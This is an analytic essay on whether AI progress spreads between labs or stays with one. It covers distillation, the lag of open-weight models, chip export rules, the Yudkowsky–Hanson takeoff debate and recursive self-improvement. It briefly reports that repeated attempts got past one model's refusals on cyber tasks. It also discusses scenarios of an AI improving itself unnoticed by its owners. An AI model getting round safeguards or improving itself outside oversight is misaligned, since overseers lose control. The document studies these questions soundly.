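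Researchers who change jobs take unpublished knowledge with them. Some have moved from OpenAI to Mistral, a smaller French company, but many others move from universities to the richest labs, attracted in part by higher pay. Junior research scientists earn around $350,000 a year at OpenAI and Anthropic, and roughly $100,000 to $200,000 at DeepSeek. Epoch AI guesses that this pay gap is part of why most Chinese AI researchers who go to American institutions stay there. Job changes therefore probably help American labs keep up with each other more than they help Chinese labs catch up.

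Shared hardware and designs make copying easier. Most leading language models use some version of the Transformer, a design that Google researchers published in 2017, and most labs train on Nvidia chips, so a technique that works in one lab has a good chance of working in another. But the Transformer's advantage over older designs grows with the amount of computing used in training, so it helped the richest labs most.

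A lab can also benefit from a rival's success without learning how it was achieved. Once one lab has shown that something works, others can fund research they would previously have considered a gamble. Epoch compares this to the four-minute mile, which more runners managed once one had done it. A lab can't keep its success secret while selling the product.

### What distillation can transfer

In distillation, a developer asks a stronger model, the teacher, many questions and trains its own model, the student, to imitate the useful answers. The term originally meant training the student on the probabilities that the teacher assigns to every possible next word. Outside customers usually see only the finished text, so distilling a rival's model normally means training on that text.

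Reuters reviewed more than 300 Chinese papers, patents, company disclosures and other documents on the use of US models to train Chinese ones, according to NDTV's *China Taps US AI Models To Train Homegrown Rivals*. In November 2024, for example, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1 and translated them with a cheaper OpenAI model. This produced 10,750 examples in two languages, which they used to train a model from the Chinese company Alibaba. A former Alibaba engineer told Reuters that the attraction was getting repeated use out of one expensive query.

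Distillation uses little text by the standards of AI training. About four billion tokens (words or pieces of words) are enough to distill DeepSeek's R1 into another model. Epoch AI estimates that MiniMax may have obtained 100 billion tokens from its exchanges with Anthropic's Claude.

How much ability distillation transfers depends on the size of the student model and on the skill being tested. R1 scored 79.8% on AIME, an American mathematics contest for school students. After distillation, a student model with 32 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a model, scored 72.6%, and one with 1.5 billion scored 28.9%. The gap was smaller on MATH, an easier set of problems, where the smallest student model scored 83.9% and R1 scored 97.3%, so the transfer looks nearly complete if measured by MATH alone.

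Epoch tentatively concludes that distillation can reduce the computing power needed for a broad range of skills several-fold, but probably not tenfold. Student models tend to do worse on skills they weren't trained for. To reason well on many kinds of problems, a model usually also needs large-scale *reinforcement learning*, in which it attempts problems itself and the training strengthens whatever led to success. The developer still has to build and pay for this training. Distillation mainly helps a follower catch up, and a lab needs new ideas or more computing power to overtake the leader.

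### DeepSeek R1: what was copied and what was new

OpenAI released o1-preview, the first version of o1, on 12 September 2024. It was the first *reasoning model*, a model that works through a problem in a long series of written steps before answering. About four months later, in January 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a reasoning model with open weights. According to Understanding AI's *The best Chinese open-weight models*, DeepSeek's app briefly passed ChatGPT at the top of Apple's app store, and Nvidia's shares fell by almost 20% within days.

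Four months is a short time to figure out how a rival's model works and train an equivalent, so DeepSeek was probably already pursuing the same idea. *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026) points out that by mid-2024 every major lab was publishing research on letting models use more computing power per question. OpenAI's success showed DeepSeek that the approach worked, and DeepSeek could build R1 on its own base model.

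DeepSeek also developed some of the methods itself. Before o1 came out, it had published GRPO, a form of reinforcement learning in which a model writes a group of answers to the same problem and the training favours those that score above the group's average. It had also developed MLA, which reduces the memory a model needs while it runs.

Distillation from o1 can't fully explain R1. OpenAI didn't show users o1's full reasoning, and DeepSeek's chatbot was the first consumer product to display a model's whole chain of steps. DeepSeek could have trained on o1's answers but not on the hidden steps behind them, though it could also have used OpenAI's outputs elsewhere in R1's training. DeepSeek seems to have learned from OpenAI that reasoning models worked, and to have found much of the method itself or in public research.

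DeepSeek also used less computing power, though estimates of how much less are rough. Epoch AI estimates that training R1 took 4 × 10<sup>24</sup> operations and guesses that o1 took ten times as many, assuming OpenAI built it on an earlier model, GPT-4o. Epoch thinks many claims about how cheap R1 was are overstated.

The widely cited four-month gap is the time DeepSeek took to produce a model of the same kind as o1, but it took longer to match o1's performance. Cloutier and colleagues tested both models on benchmarks from the period, scaling scores so that the period's best result on each benchmark was 100. DeepSeek's R1 started 12.1 points behind o1. An updated R1 closed that gap in May 2025, 8.5 months after o1-preview, but by then OpenAI and Google had released better models. Business Standard reported that Mozilla, using different benchmarks, found that R1 had nearly closed the gap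 between open and closed models by February 2025.

R1 then helped other developers catch up. They could download it, read its reasoning in full and train their own models on its outputs, without an account that OpenAI could close. Several Chinese companies followed DeepSeek in releasing their models' weights. Baidu, one of these companies, had previously kept its models closed and cited DeepSeek as a reason for the change.

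### The measured lag of open-weight models

Early open models were far behind closed ones. Meta's Llama 3 405B took more than a year to match GPT-4, according to *Is the gap between open and closed models growing?*, an analysis of results on the WeirdML benchmark. Later estimates of the lag are shorter, but they measure different things.

Epoch AI estimated in October 2025 that the best open-weight models had been three months behind the frontier on average since January 2023. For January to May 2026, it found an average of four months. It measured the lag by taking the best open model available on each day and finding the most recent date on which the best closed model was not significantly better. Because ratings on the Epoch Capabilities Index are uncertain, it randomly resampled the benchmark scores many times and recalculated the ratings each time. It counted an open model as level with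 a closed one if the open model rated higher in at least 5% of these samples.

That rule favors the open models, because a model counts as level if it has only a small chance of being better. If Epoch had required an open model's rating to be strictly higher, the average lag would have been six months. The average gap in scores also suggests a longer lag, since it was 8 points, or nearly seven months of progress at 14 points a year.

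For example, Epoch rated Kimi K2.6, an open model that Moonshot released on 20 April 2026, at 151.6. The first closed model to pass that rating was Google's Gemini 3 Pro, released on 18 November 2025 and rated 153.4. By rating alone, Kimi K2.6 was five months behind at release. The lag then grew by a day every day until a better open model arrived. An average over all days includes this waiting time, which a comparison of release dates leaves out.

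The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) measures the lag by release date and tests only cyber skills. Its *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from July 2026, estimates that open-weight models trail the best closed models by four to seven months, down from six to ten months for models released between January and September 2025. On 70 short tasks, with five attempts at each, Z.ai's GLM-5.2 did about as well as the best closed models released four months earlier. AISI also had models attack simulated computer networks, including one that requires 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got as far in these tests as Claude Opus 4.5, which was released almost seven months earlier. AISI gives the network tests less weight because it has fewer of them.

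These comparisons give little evidence about whether open models will soon match the large jump in cyber ability that AISI saw in two closed models of April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) judged GLM-5.2 significantly less capable at cyber tasks than the strongest closed American models. Both CAISI's finding and the comparisons can be right, because an open model can match the frontier of four months ago and still be far below today's if the frontier has just jumped.

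In September 2026, Mozilla estimated that open models were 4.4 months behind closed ones. Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind* explains that Mozilla fitted trends to data from METR, a non-profit that measures the length of the tasks, in human working time, that a model can complete with 50% success. Mozilla calculated that this length doubles every 3.9 months for open models and every 5.5 months for closed ones. If both rates held, open models would overtake closed ones in about a year. Open models could not overtake closed ones by copying alone, so the rates are probably a poor guide to the future. Mozilla campaigns for open models, and its chief technology officer described the report as partly advocacy.

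Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* page summarises two later estimates, both longer. One comes from a visual reasoning test in which models answer questions about photographs of IKEA furniture being assembled. The other combines cyber benchmarks.

| Estimate | What it compares | Lag of open models |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, October 2025 | General ability, average since January 2023 | About 3 months |
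| Epoch AI, May 2026 | General ability, average since January 2026 | 4 months (6 under the stricter rule) |
| AISI, July 2026 | Cyber skills, by release date | 4 to 7 months |
| Mozilla, September 2026, via Tom's Hardware | Length of task, from fitted trends | 4.4 months |
| Epoch AI, September 2026 | Reasoning about furniture assembly | About 7 months |
| Epoch AI, October 2026 | Cyber skills | 6 to 7 months |

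The longer lags come from more specialised tests. This may be partly because developers of open models train harder for well-known public benchmarks, which would inflate their general ratings. Epoch AI says its own estimate may be too low for this reason. The estimate may also be too low because labs sometimes hold back their best models, which no estimate can include. The evidence up to October 2026 seems to support a lag of four to seven months for the models on sale.

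The lag between open and closed models is different from the lag between China and the United States. Epoch AI estimated that Chinese models have trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with a range of four to 14 months. Until DeepSeek released R1, the most prominent open models were Meta's, so the early open-weight figures mostly measure how far Meta trailed other American companies.

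The lag also rises and falls as frontier labs adopt new methods. Cloutier and colleagues divide the period into three eras, each of which began when a closed lab found a new way to improve its models. They measured how long open models took to match the first closed models of each era. Open reasoning models took 8.5 months. For *agents*, models that carry out long tasks with software tools, Kimi K2.6 passed Claude Opus 4.5 after 4.8 months, and GLM-5.2 passed GPT-5.2 after six. They conclude that the catch-up time halves with each era. Three eras are weak evidence of a trend, and the researchers chose the models and benchmarks that define them. But their account explains why the lag can shrink for months and then grow suddenly when a leading lab finds a new method.

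### Signs of a widening gap in late 2026

The best open-weight model was 12 points behind the leader on the Artificial Analysis index in October 2026 and 18 points behind by late November. Claude Fable 5.2 had then reached 65, while Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro was at 47, according to Tom's Hardware's *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat*. Part of the increase may come from the index itself, because Artificial Analysis had recently changed its methods and Chinese models fell slightly further behind on the added tests. The comparison also covers only about a month, during which Anthropic released a new flagship.

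The same article estimates that Chinese models could fall up to nine months behind, but gives no method for the figure. It also applies Epoch's figure of a six-to-seven-month lag to capabilities in general, although Epoch measured only cyber skills. The reported delays in China are better evidence of the gap.

Reuters reported on 26 November that Z.ai had missed its planned November release of GLM-5.5, a model with about three trillion parameters, partly because American labs had become better at blocking distillation. The report, which The Business Times ran as *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development*, relies on anonymous sources familiar with the matter. One said new American limits on computing could push the release into 2027. Moonshot, which has released a major model about every six months, expected that interval to grow to a year or more if it lost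 all access to computing power abroad.

Longer intervals between a follower's releases would increase its average lag, even if each new model came out as close to the frontier as the last. The lag grows until the next release, so waiting adds about half the interval on average. Going from six months to twelve would add about three months. The effect would be smaller for open models as a whole, because other companies would release models in the meantime.

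A new US Commerce Department rule, which took effect on 19 November, requires data centres outside the United States to obtain a licence before they provide Chinese companies with computing power above a threshold, roughly that of 750 Nvidia H100 chips. Chinese companies had got around earlier export controls by renting American chips in other countries. Some operators that were already providing that much have until 17 February 2027 to get permission, according to VOA's *US curbs on overseas computing could delay flagship Chinese SI models* (2026).

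Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution told VOA that blocking distillation slows *post-training*, in which developers refine an existing model, so its effects appear soon, in the smaller updates between flagship models. Limits on computing power, he said, affect *pretraining*, the very large first stage that gives a new flagship its basic abilities.

The effect will also vary between companies. Paul Triolo, a consultant, told VOA that Moonshot and Alibaba depend more on Nvidia chips abroad, while Z.ai and DeepSeek have been working with the Chinese company Huawei to train on its chips. Huawei's next chip is far slower than Nvidia's newest. DeepSeek is also moving its software from Nvidia's programming platform to Huawei's. If others follow, the two countries' labs will have less hardware and code in common, and techniques may be harder to transfer between them. Chan expects the gap to widen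 in the near term but thinks Chinese labs could become less vulnerable to foreign restrictions over time.

Anthropic said in September that it had found nearly 200 million exchanges with Claude linked to suspected distillation, and attributed them to Chinese developers including Alibaba, Moonshot and Z.ai. OpenAI said it had disrupted an attempt to extract its models' hidden reasoning, and linked some of the activity to people associated with Moonshot. American security agencies alleged that Moonshot had used data from Claude Fable 5 to train its Kimi K3 model. Mozilla's report calls that claim "asserted, and unshown", and Moonshot attributes K3's gains to changes in its architecture.

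Reuters' sources say Z.ai and Moonshot slowed down when American labs improved their defences against distillation. If so, distillation must have contributed to the two companies' progress, but it can't account for all of it, because both continued to release models.

One of the sources also told Reuters that Moonshot had begun to distill models from Google and Meta as it became harder to get data from Anthropic and OpenAI. If so, one lab's defences partly divert copying to other labs. With more companies near the frontier, a follower has more models to copy, and the least protected of them limits what it can learn.

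### Who can run an open model

Anyone may download Kimi K3, but few people can run it. Its weights are about 1.56 terabytes, and Mozilla's configuration for serving it lists 64 or more accelerators, the specialised chips that run AI models. vLLM is a program for running models, and its developers say K3 needs at least eight Nvidia GB300 chips, and several groups of machines to serve many users. According to Tom's Hardware, the best smaller open model that fitted on a single server in September was 10 points below the top of the Artificial Analysis index, and the best one for a single chip was 23 points below.

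Advances take much longer to reach ordinary computers. Kimi K2 Thinking, an earlier and smaller Moonshot model, is a download of more than 600 gigabytes. Understanding AI mentions a hobbyist who got a compressed version running on a personal computer at half a token per second, so a 1,000-token answer would take over half an hour. Epoch estimated in August 2025 that models that fit on a consumer graphics card match frontier performance within a year. An advance therefore reaches companies with data centres in months and people with one good graphics card in perhaps a year.

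Most people use the large open models through companies that host them, often for much less than a closed model costs. This still differs from buying access to a closed model, because the developer can't withdraw weights it has released, and a customer refused by one host can go to another or rent hardware to run the model.

A user who wants to do harm also needs less than a household needs for everyday use. Epoch found that GLM-5.3 could turn published security fixes for Firefox into working attacks, for about $1,000 each, before users had received the fixes. When AISI tested DeepSeek's V4-Pro, the model occasionally refused cyber tasks, but a few repeated attempts got around the refusals. The Decoder describes a joint British and American test in which Kimi K3's safeguards didn't block such tasks at all.

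This differs considerably from the open-source AGI that Goertzel and Pitt had in mind. They wanted people all over the world to help build the system. They distrusted elite groups that claim to know what is best for everyone, and they cited "Linus's law", the programmers' saying that with enough people looking, every bug is easy to find. Outside theorists would be able to find and criticise design flaws before the system was finished.

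Outsiders can test an open-weight model, retrain it and study its internal workings, and AISI says that some kinds of safety research depend on this. But they can't rebuild the model or see which data produced a fault. None of the 16 notable open releases that Mozilla counted came with the information about training data that the Open Source Initiative's definition of open-source AI requires. A model's weights are also billions of numbers, which are much harder to check than readable code. Companies can also stop releasing open models. Meta's chief executive called them the way forward in 2024, but the company didn't release the weights of its 2026 flagship.

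Goertzel and Pitt accepted that terrorists might use an open project to build something dangerous. They were partly reassured that terrorist groups had made little use of dangerous knowledge that was already public, apparently because their members seldom had the skill to turn it into working technology. A capable open-weight model weakens that reassurance because it supplies some of the skill as well as the knowledge.

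### Whether improvements stay with their makers

The claim that improvements stay inside one project describes the current industry poorly, and Hanson's picture describes it better. Reasoning models were the most important new method of the period, and several labs had their own within months. Open models have trailed the frontier by about four to seven months, and they caught up with the first agents faster than they had with the first reasoning models.

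But the spread is incomplete. Every model at the frontier of Epoch's index from 2023 to early 2026 was American, so Chinese labs followed closely without taking the lead. Labs that copy a method still need the chips to use it at the same scale, so a leader can keep an advantage in computing power long after its ideas have become common knowledge. The restrictions of November 2026 are meant to preserve that advantage.

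Most ways that advances spread also depend on the maker exposing something, through papers, departing staff or products on sale. The record therefore counts against the claim as a description of ordinary AI research, but the claim could still hold for the case Yudkowsky had in mind, an AI that rewrites itself in private.

If the leading labs stopped releasing their best models, the first effect would be to make distillation less useful to rivals, who could train only on the outputs of older models still on sale. Rivals would also learn later, or not at all, that a new method worked.

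Labs already create a smaller delay of this kind between finishing a model and selling it. OpenAI took 218 days to release GPT-4 after it finished training the model. Cloutier and colleagues calculate that if Anthropic finished training Mythos in mid-February 2026, 114 days passed before it released Claude Fable 5 in June. A rival that needed four months after release to catch up would reach that level almost eight months after Anthropic did. The real difference is probably smaller, because rivals also finish their models before they release them.

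A lab that stopped selling its best model would lose a lot of income to its competitors. On OpenRouter, a marketplace for access to models, closed providers took 96% of the revenue between May and September 2025. Withholding the model would also do little to stop copying while other labs kept selling theirs, as Moonshot's reported move to Google and Meta suggests. Imitation would slow sharply only if all the leading labs withheld their best models, or if one lab got so far ahead that the others' models were no longer worth copying.

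Labs would find it hardest to stop advances from spreading through job changes, since researchers remember what they have worked on. But departing researchers would take less knowledge with them if AI systems did most of the research, because fewer people would know how the newest methods worked.

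## Whether progress has been fast and confined to one project

The forecast of a fast local takeoff combines two predictions, that progress will be fast and that it will be confined to one project, and either could come true without the other. One company could slowly pull away from its rivals over ten years, or the whole industry could advance together in a few months. The early writers disagreed more about whether progress would be confined to one project than about how fast it would be.

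| Writer | Speed | Place |
|---|---|---|
| Yudkowsky | Weeks or hours, once an AI can improve itself | One project |
| Bostrom | Possibly very fast | One project, if takeoff is short compared with its lead |
| Hanson | An economy that doubles in months | Spread across many firms |
| Hall | Very fast for the group | A community of AGIs that trade |
| Goertzel and Pitt | Possibly very fast; a slow start recommended | A community of AGIs, as a recommendation |
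| Omohundro | No forecast | Many systems, as an assumption |

*AI Governance Should Prioritize Control and Knowledge Boundaries Over Limiting Intelligence* (Luuk, 2026) quotes the standard definitions of a fast takeoff: Bostrom's "minutes, hours, or days" and Yudkowsky's "weeks or less", from 2008. Nothing that fast has happened. Progress since 2023 has been fast by the standards of most technologies, but it has taken years, and the labs have used rapidly growing inputs to achieve it. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that the computing power needed to reach a given capability falls to a third each year. It also cites estimates that frontier labs' staff grows two- to threefold a year and that the supply of AI chips grows a little over threefold.

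Progress hasn't been confined to one project either. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) reports that in March the first and fourth companies were 22 points apart on the Arena leaderboard, where people vote between two models' answers. At that gap, voters would prefer the leader's answer to the fourth company's only about 53% of the time.

So far, neither half of the forecast has come true. How much this counts against the forecast depends on what it implied about the years before AGI.

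### The 2023 review of the debate

*Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM*, posted on the forum LessWrong in 2023, assessed which of the two men had predicted better. "Foom" was the debaters' word for a fast local takeoff. To avoid cherry-picking quotations, the reviewer used a single document of about 700 pages, which contains the 2008 blog posts, a 2011 in-person debate and later summaries by both sides. The reviewer included only predictions for which strong evidence had since appeared, and asked which man's view would have left someone who believed it more surprised by events.

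The table gives each claim in the form Yudkowsky would have accepted. The last column is not part of the review.

| Claim | Who did better, according to the review | What it bears on |
|---|---|---|
| Cyc is not a promising route to machine intelligence | Yudkowsky | Neither speed nor place |
| AI will come before emulations of whole brains | Yudkowsky, by a little | Neither |
| AIs won't easily exchange what they have learned | Hanson | Place |
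| Improvements in one project won't help others much | Hanson | Place |
| Algorithms matter far more than computing power | Hanson | Both |
| Human knowledge matters little, given the right design | Unclear | Speed |
| A few deep insights separate AI from the human level | Hanson, on one reading | Both |

Hanson had admired the size of Cyc's hand-written store of facts and expected serious AI projects to import it. By 2011 he had partly conceded that he was wrong about this. He also thought whole-brain emulation (scanning a human brain and running the copy on a computer) was only slightly more likely than AI to come first. The fact that it didn't therefore counts only a little against his forecast.

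The disagreement about whether AIs could share knowledge mattered more. Yudkowsky had seen so many incompatible designs at AGI conferences that he could hardly imagine two of them trading knowledge. He thought even AIs of the same design would form concepts "written in a different language". Hanson replied that new technologies usually start out in many styles and then converge. AI designs did converge, mostly on the Transformer. Developers now routinely reuse parts of one network in another, and can sometimes merge two versions of an image generator by averaging their weights.

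However, Yudkowsky's claim that improvements would stay within one project assumed that takeoff would happen in a world like that of 2008, where projects had "completely incommensurable architectures". That condition no longer holds, so he has lost his main reason for expecting improvements to stay within one project, but this doesn't show that they would spread during a takeoff.

He was further off on computing power. He estimated that a desktop computer from 2008, or perhaps even 1996, could run a mind about as smart as a human's. The reviewer dates the modern boom to AlexNet, a 2012 image-recognition system whose makers used graphics chips to train a much larger network than had been practical before. From then until 2020, the computing power used for training runs doubled about every six months. This is probably the strongest evidence against the idea that a small team could build such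 a mind in a basement.

The reviewer did not settle how valuable human knowledge is. In 2017 AlphaGo Zero reached superhuman strength at Go without studying any human games, and Yudkowsky cited this as evidence for his side. Hanson answered that his view had always allowed for rapid improvement in narrow tools. Language models are far more general than AlphaGo Zero, and they learn from a large share of everything people have written.

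Yudkowsky has also said that he predicted simple designs would generalise widely. The reviewer searched the document and found no clear statement of this, but did find his estimate that about ten insights, or perhaps only one or two, would take AI from below human level to above it. Hanson expected thousands of small improvements, which is closer to how the labs describe their work.

The reviewer concluded that Hanson did a little better overall, but readers disputed several of the judgments. One reader would have scored the claim about exchanging learned content in Yudkowsky's favor, since developers mostly train each new system afresh, and the claim about human knowledge in Hanson's, since language models mostly imitate people. Overall, the same reader gave Yudkowsky a clear advantage on short timelines and very general designs, and Hanson a clear advantage on computing power, heavy investment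 and large projects that sell their output to the world. The point about timelines seems weak, because Yudkowsky said during the debate that he didn't know which decade AI would arrive in. The point about generality is stronger, and it also bears on speed, because a system that can learn almost any job can learn to do AI research.

Another reader argued that small models were starting to match predecessors ten times their size with a tenth of the training computation, which would support Yudkowsky's emphasis on algorithms. A third replied that even the estimates most favourable to Yudkowsky attribute about half of the progress to computing power. A later commenter criticised both men more harshly, writing that a prediction may have been closer to astrology than to forecasting if people still argue about whether it came true.

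### Whether the years before AGI test the forecast

The main defence of the takeoff view is that it concerned what happens once AI can do AI research. Until then, while people still make most of the discoveries, the two sides expect much the same thing. Yudkowsky's sentence about "weeks or less" begins with "post-criticality", meaning after self-improvement becomes self-sustaining, so this condition was part of his original claim.

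The defence is stronger for the forecast of a fast takeoff than for the forecast of a local one. Yudkowsky's reasons for expecting a local takeoff drew on the state of AI in 2008, including its incompatible designs and the small role he saw for hardware. Those reasons could be tested before AGI, and several failed.

Steven Byrnes, who studies brain-like AI, offered a different defence in his 2025 essay *Foom & Doom*. He expects AGI to come from a new kind of AI that learns more like the human brain, and he doubts that today's language models will get there. The brain shows that general intelligence doesn't require a giant data centre. Byrnes guesses that once such a design first does something impressive, it might need between zero and 30 person-years of further research to become superhuman. If he is right, the close race among today's labs is almost no evidence about takeoff, because those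 labs are building a different technology.

Whether rivals would have time to copy the design depends on where in that range the answer lies. If it is 30 person-years, a team of ten would need three years, and rivals have copied recent methods in well under one. If it is near zero, they would have no time. Byrnes's argument also requires that the big labs, with their staff and AI assistants, fail to find the design first. The record so far neither rules this out nor supports it.

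Luuk, who works at the drug company Pfizer, argues that even a superintelligence would be slowed by having to wait for experimental results. In his simulations, a more intelligent agent picks useful hypotheses more often, but each test takes the same time whoever runs it. An agent that goes straight to a useful hypothesis 90% of the time can be at most nine times as fast as one that does so 10% of the time. An agent that always chose well needed 902 units of time when tests were slow and 9.4 when they were a hundred times faster. Luuk concedes that the argument is weaker for purely digital work, which includes most AI research. But some digital experiments are slow too, such as when a lab has to train a large model for months to find out whether an idea works.

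### How strong the evidence is

Evidence favours one view over another to the extent that the first view made it more likely. Suppose that having several closely matched and very expensive labs today was 10% likely under the 2008 version of fast local takeoff (a small team with little hardware) and 60% likely under the shared-growth view. The record then favours shared growth by 6 to 1. Someone who had thought the two views equally likely should now give fast local takeoff about a 14% chance.

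In a revised version, large labs stay close until AI can do the research, and only then does one pull away. If this version gave today's landscape a 50% chance, the ratio would fall to 1.2 to 1, and the same person would end at about 45%, almost where they started. These numbers are illustrative, but they show that most of the dispute about the record is over which version to test.

Testing the revised version is fair if people held it before the evidence came in. Someone who had put 60% of their belief in fast local takeoff on the small-team version and 40% on the revised one would have given today's landscape a 26% chance (0.6 × 10% + 0.4 × 50%). The record then favours shared growth by about 2.3 to 1, and the probability of fast local takeoff falls from 50% to 30%. The revised version's share of that probability rises from 40% to 77%. A believer may therefore reasonably switch to the revised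 version, but fast local takeoff as a whole is still less likely than they had thought.

Yudkowsky wrote that he couldn't rule out a large agency running its project on huge amounts of hardware from the beginning, though he found this case hard to analyse and expected AI to be mostly about algorithms. His own organisation was raising money in 2006 to build a self-improving AI. He seems to have put most of his probability on the small-team version, so 1.2 to 1 is too generous to him and 6 to 1 is too harsh.

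The 60% for shared growth should be examined in the same way, because it isn't fair to drop the failed parts of only one side's view. Hanson's position in 2008 also included hopes for Cyc and doubts that a few general designs would do so much. If today's landscape had only a 30% chance under his whole position, that position's advantage over the small-team version would be 3 to 1, and the revised version of fast local takeoff would do better than it.

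Anyone offering a revised forecast should also say what would count against it. If AI systems came to do most of the research at several labs, and the labs stayed within a few months of one another for a year or two afterwards, that would be strong evidence against both versions of fast local takeoff. No one can run that test yet. In *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a RAND study that language models drafted under human direction, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) find that the field lacks resolved forecasts to calibrate on. They identify how much AI speeds up AI research as the most relevant leading indicator of rapid gains.

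### What the disputants think now

Yudkowsky has accepted that recent results came from spending huge amounts on computing, and that if AGI arrives soon, it will probably come the same way. He attributes this to the limits of the researchers rather than to a basic fact about intelligence. He has also called for an international ban on large clusters of AI chips, which would do little to stop a project that needed only one desktop computer. His 2025 book with Nate Soares, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, puts less weight on who builds superintelligence. A reader can accept its conclusion and still expect several labs to reach superintelligence at about the same time.

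Hanson was still sceptical of a local takeoff in his 2023 essay *AI Risk, Again*. He argued that it would require a series of unlikely things, including one system finding a way to improve itself that is far better than any before it, without its owners noticing in time. His forecast of how the industry would look has needed less revision than Yudkowsky's.

Goertzel has moved closest to a fast takeoff. In *Ben Goertzel Wants to Build AGI Even FASTER*, Shapira's 2026 podcast interview with him, he expects human-level AGI around 2029, give or take a few years, and a massive increase in capability six to twelve months later. He thinks an AGI could make itself ten or a hundred times more efficient by rewriting its own software, and that better chips would add a similar gain over the following year or two. He expects the massive increase to take months instead of a week only because an AGI might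 be cautious about altering its own machinery, as a person would be about upgrading their own brain with a soldering iron.

Goertzel's position on whether one project will reach AGI first is harder to pin down. He wants development to be decentralised, hopes for a network with no central owner, and fears an American and a Chinese AI each modifying itself faster to outdo the other. But he also told Shapira that he would double everyone's speed if he could, because he expects his own group to reach AGI before the big companies and the Chinese government do. He thinks language models will be a component of AGI, not its centre, so like Byrnes he needn't treat the current ranking of labs as a guide to who will get there first.

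### How much AI research AI now does

The revised forecast depends on AI taking over AI research, and by 2026 the labs had begun to publish figures on this. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes a progression from people writing all the code, to chatbots supplying short snippets, to agents writing and editing whole files. In September the company added a measure called the R&D Automation Index. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* explains that the index uses an Epoch AI scale from AL0, where AI plays no part, to AL5, where AI works without humans. At AL4 the AI "leads", meaning it completes most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises.

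Anthropic rated its work using internal records such as Slack messages and found that Claude led 26% of its AI research and development in August 2026. Mint gives the starting figure as under 1% in February, and The Business Times' *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work* gives 1% in March. At least 90% of the work was at AL3 or above, where AI collaborates closely with people or leads, and none was at AL5. About 30,000 agents were active on the company's main internal platform at any one time.

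The index measures how people and AI divide the work, and it can rise quickly while progress speeds up much less. If Claude did its 26% instantly and the other 74% took as long as before, research would run only 1.35 times as fast. The true figure could be higher because Claude also helps with much of the rest. However, The Decoder's *Anthropic says Claude now writes over 90% of its code* reports that human review of code has become a new bottleneck at the company. Anthropic has not found a sustained doubling of its overall pace of progress. Anthropic also produced the ratings itself, but Ghaffary, in *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development*, reports that it plans to give outside evaluators access comparable to its employees', which could allow them to check the ratings.

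OpenAI's figures show a similar rise in use. Willison (2026) describes a company chart in which the median researcher's daily spending on coding agents climbs from almost nothing in February to about $600 in late August. Most of the increase came after July, which Willison guesses is when staff got access to the model that became GPT-6 Astra. In July OpenAI also said that the share of its research computing going to internal coding agents had grown a hundredfold in six months. The spending shows that researchers find the agents worth paying for, but it doesn't measure how much faster they make discoveries.

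METR ran a more direct test using the NanoGPT speedrun, in which volunteers compete to train a small language model in the shortest time. Training had become 33 times faster after 82 improvements, and METR estimated that each further one per cent took people about 16 hours of work, or $2,500, most of it spent on ideas that failed. It then gave six AI models up to $10,000 each to improve on a record from March 2026. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* reports that the agents made only small contributions. They joined after people had found the easier improvements, so the test may understate what agents could do on a newer problem.

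### Whether the feedback sustains itself

Writers use "recursive self-improvement" so differently that a claim that it has begun may mean very little. METR's *Economics of recursive self-improvement* (2026), a note by two of the paper's authors, points out that some people apply the term to any feedback from AI to AI research, and others only to fully autonomous improvement or to growth that keeps speeding up. Cunningham and colleagues define *self-sustaining acceleration* instead. It occurs when AI systems alone are enough to make progress accelerate, with no growth in human labour, chips or other outside inputs. Their condition is

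(return to research) × (effect of capability on research effort) × (effect of efficiency on capability) > 1

They put the first term at about 1, because research effort and the efficiency of algorithms have both roughly tripled each year. They put the third at 6.5, meaning that making algorithms 2.7 times as efficient adds 6.5 points on the Epoch index. The condition therefore holds if one more Epoch point raises research effort by about 15%. Each one-point gain would then lead to enough extra research to yield another, indefinitely.

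The estimate of the actual figure starts from a survey in which Anthropic's engineers reported being four times as productive with Claude. Anthropic's models had improved by 16 points since early 2025, when studies found no clear benefit from AI. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9% per point. At that rate, one point of improvement leads to a little over half a point more, then to about a third of a point, and the extra gains shrink toward zero.

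Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure is probably too high. METR also questions such surveys in its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026), which criticises Anthropic for overlooking the possibility that research could speed up substantially before full automation. But 9% is an average over the whole period, and the effect has probably been growing. If the entire fourfold gain had come in the last eight points, the effect would be 19% per point, which is above the threshold. The METR researchers call the calibration "very loose" and say they can't rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

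Such an acceleration could also stall. Labs may run short of chips for experiments, or AI may speed up only part of the work. If training a model involves two processes that use equal amounts of computing power, and AI improves only one, training would become at most twice as efficient, even if that process no longer needed any computing power. Cunningham and colleagues also think AI progress could accelerate in tasks that are easy to check, such as coding and mathematics, well before it does in everything else. In a 2025 survey they cite, experts gave a median 20% chance that growth in effective computing power would triple by 2029, and superforecasters gave 8%.

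None of this settles where an acceleration would happen. Burtsev (2026), in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, treats that question mathematically. He defines a reproduction number, similar to the one for an epidemic,

R = χa / σ

where *a* is how much a gain in AI capability could raise research productivity, *χ* is the share of this that survives testing and reaches the next system, and *σ* is how quickly further progress gets harder. Above 1, each gain leads to a larger one. In the basic model, buying more chips or hiring more people speeds up progress without changing R, so a lab can advance very quickly without being anywhere near takeoff.

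Even when R is above 1, the time it takes to build each new system limits the speed. If R is 1.5 and a new system takes six months, an extra gain can double no faster than about every ten months. Doubling every week at the same R would require a new system about every four days. Yudkowsky's timescale therefore requires either a much higher R or an AI that can improve itself without the long training runs that labs now rely on.

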